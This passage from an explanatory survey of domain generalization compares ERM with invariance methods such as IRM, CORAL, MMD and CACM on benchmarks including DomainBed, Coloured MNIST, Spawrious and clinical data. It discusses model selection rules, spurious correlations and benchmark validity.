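3. Use a fixed rule to select one of the 20.
4. Repeat this for every environment, then repeat the whole study three times with new random choices.

This required 45,900 neural networks.

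The selection rule matters because nobody has labels from a new environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a selection rule is incomplete, since choosing its settings requires an assumption about how the new environment relates to the old ones. They compared three rules, and the table gives the accuracy in per cent, averaged over all seven datasets. CORAL and MMD both penalise differences in the distribution of learned features between environments.

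| Select the model with the highest accuracy on | ERM | IRM | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| unused data from the training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| training environments left out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 (MMD) |
| data from the test environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 (MMD) |

No method beat ERM by more than one point under any rule. The last rule uses information that would not be available in practice, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to compare methods.

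Their version of ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets, including PACS (85.7% against 84.5%). They suspect this was due to a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation, which randomly crops images, changes their colours and sometimes turns them grey. They describe augmentation as a way of removing features. The augmentation in DomainBed therefore already helps ERM ignore colour, and it was chosen by people who knew that colour was unlikely to matter.

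The theory offers a reason for ERM's success. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think that in six of the seven datasets, the environment changes the images but probably not the relation between image and label. That is covariate shift, and the sample-size bounds of Ahuja and colleagues gave no reason to prefer IRM in that case.

The exception is Coloured MNIST, the digit benchmark with an unstable colour. ERM averaged 52.0% on it and IRM 51.8%, but these averages hide very different results. As *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) explains, standard methods do well in two of the three environments and fail in the one where the correlation reverses. Colour matches the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of the images in the three environments, while shape matches it in 75%. Pooling then gives:

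| Test environment | Colour matches label in pooled training data | Better feature in training | Its test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | shape | 75% |
| 80% | 50% | shape | 75% |
| 10% | 85% | colour | 10% |

The average is 53.3%, close to what ERM achieved. ERM relies on the shortcut unless its training data include a reversal. The same paper tested this by adding a fourth environment. When colour matched the label in 70% of the new images, accuracy in the worst environment remained far below accuracy in the typical one. When it matched in 20%, most of the gap disappeared. This fits the pooled rates. With the 10% environment held out, colour matches the label in 80% of the training images in the first case and 63% in the second, so shape becomes the better predictor only in the second.

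Selecting models on the test environment raised average accuracy on Coloured MNIST to 70.2% for IRM and 58.5% for ERM. IRM could therefore learn a better predictor, but selecting by accuracy on the training environments would not favour it, because a model that uses colour scores higher there.

### Results on the same datasets in 2026

Some newer methods beat ERM on these datasets, but the choice of network often matters as much as the method. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) uses DomainBed's protocol with two kinds of network. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) freezes a smaller pre-trained network and trains only a few layers on top of it. The table compares average accuracy on PACS, in per cent.

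| Study | Pre-trained network | ERM | IRM | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | ResNet-50 | 85.7 | 84.4 | 86.0 (CORAL) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 83.8 | 81.1 | 86.4 (SAGM) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | DeiT-S/16, a vision transformer | 86.2 | not reported | 90.9 (MESSI) |
| Behnam and Wang | ResNet-18, frozen | 62.2 | 62.2 | 64.3 (SaCRL) |

SAGM looks for solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. It beat ERM by 2.6 points in the 2026 comparison, but by only 0.7 points if we use the 2020 ERM result, which came from the same type of network and selection rule. IRM's results vary even more. Over the four datasets that both studies cover, it trailed ERM by less than two points in 2020 and by 7.6 points in 2026.

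Nguyen and colleagues propose MESSI, which adds several small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sets how much each expert contributes to a prediction. MESSI aligns the features of a class between two environments mainly when the same expert handles that class in both. On PACS, its accuracy was 4.7 points higher than that of ERM on the standard transformer. But ERM with the same experts and router reached 89.1%, so 2.9 of those points came from the architecture. Aligning every pair of environments lowered accuracy to 87.1%.

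Nguyen and colleagues attribute this loss to the number of constraints. Each additional environment rules out more representations, including some that are informative in most environments. They tested this on digits that varied in rotation and colour, increasing the number of training environments from 3 to 17 without adding examples. Colour was useless in the test environment, and a model using only shape could score about 75%. With 17 environments, CORAL scored 69.4% with a weak penalty and 59.8% with a penalty 500 times as strong. MESSI scored 73.5%, although training it on PACS with a ResNet-50 took about 12 times as long as ERM.

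SaCRL's gain is harder to interpret. Behnam and Wang chose its penalty weight by accuracy in the test environment, and ERM has no such weight to tune. They also trained the whole network in one case, with photographs as the test environment, and SaCRL scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%.

Photographs are a weak test for these networks because, even when the training data contains no photographs, the networks have been pre-trained on ImageNet's. With the frozen network, ERM scored 93.2% on photographs and 37.6% on sketches. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises DomainBed for leaving the use of pre-trained weights out of its definition of the task.

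### Tests that reverse a correlation

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) is an image benchmark in which the background paired with each dog breed changes between training and test. It contains 152,064 photorealistic images of four breeds against six backgrounds. A text-to-image model generated the images, and a captioning model helped to remove those without a visible dog.

In the simpler version, each of the four breeds has its own background in 97% of the images in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining images have the same background for every breed. In the test data, the breeds swap backgrounds. For example, if most Labradors in training stand on snow, the test data may show dachshunds on snow.

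In the other version, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds and the other two breeds share another pair. The pairs swap in the test data. Lynch and colleagues made three datasets of each version. They selected models on data from the training environments, where every method scored 98–99%. Average test accuracies over the six datasets were much lower:

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
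| ERM | 63.1% | 70.2% |
| IRM | 60.6% | 71.9% |
| Group DRO | 63.5% | 72.6% |
| CORAL | 70.8% | 77.5% |
| MMD-AAE | 71.9% | 70.2% |

ERM's errors varied with the background. On one of the harder datasets, its most common mistake was to label dachshunds on snow as Labradors. Since the breed is visible, the background adds little or no information about the label. The failure therefore resembles the one on Waterbirds, where training leads a network to use the background unnecessarily.

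CORAL beat ERM by more than seven points with either network, a clear advantage that it did not have in DomainBed. But in the version with pairs, comparing the training environments does not reveal one of the spurious relations. The pair of backgrounds identifies the pair of breeds perfectly in both environments, and this relation reverses only in the test data. CORAL may still help because individual backgrounds move between breeds or environments, which makes features that recognise a particular background less stable. The ranking also depends on the network, since MMD-AAE led with the smaller one but was only level with ERM with the larger one.

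Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared natural and artificial shifts in the same medical data. One task was to predict in-hospital deaths from patients' first 48 hours in intensive care. They trained on three US regions and tested on the South. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for random ranking and below 0.5 when a model tends to rank survivors as more at risk than patients who die.

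The natural shift did not hurt ERM, which scored 0.879 in the South, compared with 0.852 for a model trained there. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the South was probably not a meaningfully different environment. When they strengthened the penalties of the invariance methods, performance fell.

They then added an artificial feature equal to the label, but flipped at a rate that depended on the region. The rate was 0.9 in the test region, so the feature usually differed from the label there.

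| Average flip rate in training | ERM | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.305 | 0.400 |
| 0.3 | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| 0.5 | 0.865 | 0.872 |

At a rate of 0.5, the feature is useless in the pooled data and ERM largely ignores it. At 0.1, ERM relies on it so heavily that its ranking is worse than random, as is every other method's. In another test, Zhang and colleagues added label-related noise to patients' recorded weight and reversed the relation in the test region. In the most extreme case, ERM scored 0.209 and the other methods scored between 0.191 and 0.234.

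Changing how models were selected helped more than changing the training method. Zhang and colleagues selected the model that did best in a separate environment where the artificial feature had a flip rate of 0.5. With a training flip rate of 0.1, this raised ERM from 0.305 to 0.678 and IRM from 0.347 to 0.733. A small labelled dataset in which a suspected shortcut is uninformative can therefore be useful even if it is only used to choose between models.

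In another experiment, the researchers removed patients so that 60–80% of the men but only 5–15% of the women in the training regions died, while 10% of the men and 50% of the women in the test region died. ERM scored 0.766 without gender as a feature and 0.652 with it. In the heart disease example from Blaas and colleagues, adding age helped because the rate of disease at each age stayed the same. Adding gender did harm here because men died more often than women in the training regions but less often in the test region. None of the other methods consistently improved on ERM.

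In diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays at a hospital outside the United States, ERM scored 0.718, compared with 0.841 for a model trained on that hospital's data. CORAL scored 0.756 on the same task but did slightly worse than ERM at predicting eight diagnoses together. No method reliably removed the loss caused by the change of hospital.

### Which shifts can reveal a spurious feature

Salaudeen and colleagues argued in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that many benchmarks cannot show whether a model relies on spurious features. In these benchmarks, models with higher accuracy in the training environments also have higher accuracy in new ones, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". If using a spurious feature raises both accuracies, the benchmark rewards models for using it. A benchmark that can reveal this reliance should therefore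 not show a strong positive correlation between the two accuracies.

The earlier example with two symptom scores shows how large the shift has to be. ERM predicts sickness when $x_1 + 2x_2$ is positive. If the mean of the unstable score $X_2$ in sick patients changes from 2 to $m$, with the opposite change in healthy patients, ERM's accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+2m}{\sqrt5}\right)$$

A classifier that uses only the stable score $X_1$ stays at 84.1%.

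| Mean of $X_2$ in sick patients | ERM | $X_1$ only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (as in training) | 98.7% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 91.0% | 84.1% |
| 0.62 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 67.3% | 84.1% |
| −2 | 9.0% | 84.1% |

When the spurious score loses half its strength, ERM's accuracy falls by almost eight points, but ERM still does better than the stable classifier, so removing the spurious feature would be a mistake in this environment. The score's mean has to fall by more than two thirds before the stable classifier does better. It doesn't have to reverse, though reversal makes the difference easy to see.

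To test for a spurious feature, a benchmark needs both a weak correlation between the two accuracies and evidence that the feature's relation to the label is what changed. The correlation can be weak for other reasons. For example, models' accuracy in California poorly predicted their accuracy in Puerto Rico, but a missing feature, English proficiency, accounted for most of the loss. A change in the label equation can also weaken the correlation. In both cases, a method that removes the label's effects may not help.

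DomainBed's results are still a reason to use ERM if future environments resemble those in DomainBed, whatever features the model relies on. But they are weak evidence that ERM would perform well in an environment where a shortcut's correlation with the label reverses.

### Benchmarks that disagree about the best method

Even benchmarks designed to contain spurious correlations can favour different methods. Bell and colleagues found that results on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated across 22 methods. They proposed three conditions that a useful benchmark should meet:

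- *ERM fails on some groups.* Its accuracy should differ between groups, since otherwise there is no problem for other methods to solve.
- *Methods get different scores.* If all of them do equally well, the benchmark cannot help anyone choose.
- *Similar benchmarks agree.* Benchmarks should rank methods more similarly the closer they are in $K$, the measure of how much the worst group benefits when training gives every group equal weight.

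The table shows some of their results. The spread is the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups, in percentage points. Agreement measures how strongly similarity in $K$ goes with similar results, so higher values are better.

| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread across groups | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 0.34 |
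| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 0.30 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | −0.01 |
| MNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | −0.04 |

Bell and colleagues built two of these benchmarks to check their approach. Citybirds copies Waterbirds but uses urban and rural backgrounds, and it behaved almost identically. Animals vs. Plants records whether each image comes from Asia or Europe, which is so hard to infer from the picture that a model can't use it as a shortcut. As expected, its $K$ was low. ImageNetBG, which tests the influence of image backgrounds, failed all three conditions.

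MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, met the first two conditions but not the third. Its low $K$ suggests that negation words are not the main source of difficulty. However, group DRO clearly raised worst-group accuracy on MNLI in the results that Kirichenko and colleagues compiled. Both findings can hold because $K$ compares the probabilities that models assign to the correct labels. A model can classify more examples correctly and still score worse on this measure if it assigns very low probabilities to the correct labels of the examples it gets wrong.

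For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues recommend calculating $K$ and looking for methods that did well on the benchmark with the closest $K$. This avoids averaging over benchmarks that measure different problems. Calculating $K$ requires a record of the groups, and $K$ becomes less reliable when that record contains errors.

### Matching the constraint to the way the data arose

One reason for the disagreement is that methods enforce different kinds of independence, and each kind suits some causal structures but not others. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extend the conditions of Veitch and colleagues to data with several spurious attributes. They assume that some unobserved features of the image cause the label, and that these features and the attributes together produce the image. For each attribute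 $A$, the constraint on the representation $\phi$ depends on how $A$ is related to the label $Y$:

| Relation between attribute and label | Example | Suitable constraint |
|---|---|---|
| None | rotation of a digit | $\phi \perp A$ |
| The label causes the attribute | colour in Coloured MNIST | $\phi \perp A \mid Y$ |
| They share a hidden cause | sentiment and helpfulness of a review | $\phi \perp A$ |
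| The sample was selected on both | gender and death in the hospital experiment | $\phi \perp A \mid Y$ |

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", and the bar means "among examples with the same". If the environment is also related to the features that cause the label, these constraints hold only within each environment. This can happen when one hospital sees more women than another and sex affects the disease.

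Kaur and colleagues prove that no single constraint is correct in all these cases. They also prove that if a predictor violates a constraint that the label's causes satisfy, its risk is higher in some environment consistent with the graph than in others. Satisfying the constraints does not guarantee good predictions, since a constant prediction satisfies all of them.

CACM applies the constraints that match how the recorded attributes relate to the label. It was tested on digits with an unstable colour, an unstable rotation, or both. C-MMD is a version of MMD that compares environments only among examples with the same label.

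| Method | Colour | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
| IRM | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| MMD | 29.7% | 62.2% | 24.1% |
| C-MMD | 29.4% | 62.3% | 32.2% |
| CACM | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

All five methods did equally well when only rotation changed. Rotation carries no information about the label, so using it as a shortcut would not help ERM predict the label. When colour changed too, only CACM did better than random guessing.

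The way Coloured MNIST is constructed helps to explain why MMD fails on it. Half the images are red and half are green in every environment, so colour has the same overall distribution everywhere and MMD does not penalise its use. Among images with the same label, the share of each colour differs by only ten percentage points between the original training environments, which gives C-MMD a weak signal. CACM is also given the colour of each image, so it can penalise any dependence on colour directly. Its advantage may therefore come partly from having the attribute recorded and partly from using the right constraint.

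Behnam and Wang designed SaCRL to work without causal knowledge. It measures how strongly a representation violates each of three constraints and gives most weight to the one violated least. On Coloured MNIST, it selected the anti-causal constraint in 92% of runs. Its 45.2% accuracy in the reversed environment was better than ERM's 27.2% and IRM's 21.3%, but still worse than guessing.

IRM's low score is more likely due to a weak penalty or difficult optimisation than to enforcing the wrong constraint, which is their explanation. In the standard construction of Coloured MNIST, the digit's shape satisfies all three constraints, including IRM's, because its distribution and its relation to the label are the same in both training environments. CIRCE, which always enforces the anti-causal constraint, scored only 10.3%, so choosing a suitable constraint does not ensure that training will find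 a predictor that uses shape.

On PACS, SaCRL selected different constraints depending on which environment was held out, and statistical tests rejected all three constraints each time. Real environments may not fit any of these simple structures exactly. Choosing the least violated constraint can still be useful, but it does not identify the true causal graph.

### Text and large pre-trained models

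Tests on text show the same contrast between natural changes of environment and deliberately added shortcuts. IRM beat ERM every time in the experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues, who added the shortcuts to the data. Specialised methods had no such advantage over ERM in a comparison that used existing datasets as the environments.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several types of data. For sentiment analysis from text, video and audio, they treated each dataset as an environment. ERM classified 65.6% of examples correctly. The best of eight specialised methods reached 66.6%, and four of the eight did worse than ERM. A model trained on the target dataset reached 75.2%. All the models used text features from BERT, so pre-training on text had not removed the effect of changing datasets.

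Dong and colleagues describe the gains from specialised methods as marginal overall, but some were larger. In diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound, the best method, MOOSA, scored 78.2%, compared with 69.9% for ERM. MBCD, which did best at recognising kitchen activities from video and audio, scored only 69.1% on motor faults, slightly below ERM. A method that helps on one task is therefore not necessarily a good default for others.

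They also tested large pre-trained models without training them on the tasks, including CLIP, which was trained to match images with text from a very large collection. The activity datasets were HAC, whose environments are humans, animals and cartoon figures, and EPIC-Kitchens, which contains first-person videos from three kitchens.

| Model | HAC | EPIC-Kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, largest version tested | 91.1% | 33.0% |
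| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 74.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 87.0% | 35.7% |
| ERM trained on other environments | 68.9% | 59.8% |
| Model trained on the test environment | 92.8% | 71.1% |

On HAC, CLIP came within two points of a model trained on the test environment. Dong and colleagues attribute this to pre-training that covers many visual styles. In covariate-shift terms, cartoons are new inputs for a model trained only on videos of people and animals, but not for CLIP. ERM did far better than CLIP on fine-grained actions filmed from the actor's viewpoint, which are probably much rarer in CLIP's training data.

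Pre-training on a broad dataset does not by itself make a model ignore backgrounds. The networks in Spawrious were pre-trained on ImageNet before seeing the artificial dogs, and they still mistook breeds when the backgrounds changed. Lynch and colleagues also tried a vision transformer, which performed poorly. Nguyen and colleagues found that replacing a pre-trained ResNet-50 with a pre-trained transformer raised ERM's accuracy on PACS from 83.8% to 86.2%, but lowered it from 47.2% to 42.0% on Terra Incognita, where the environments are different camera locations.
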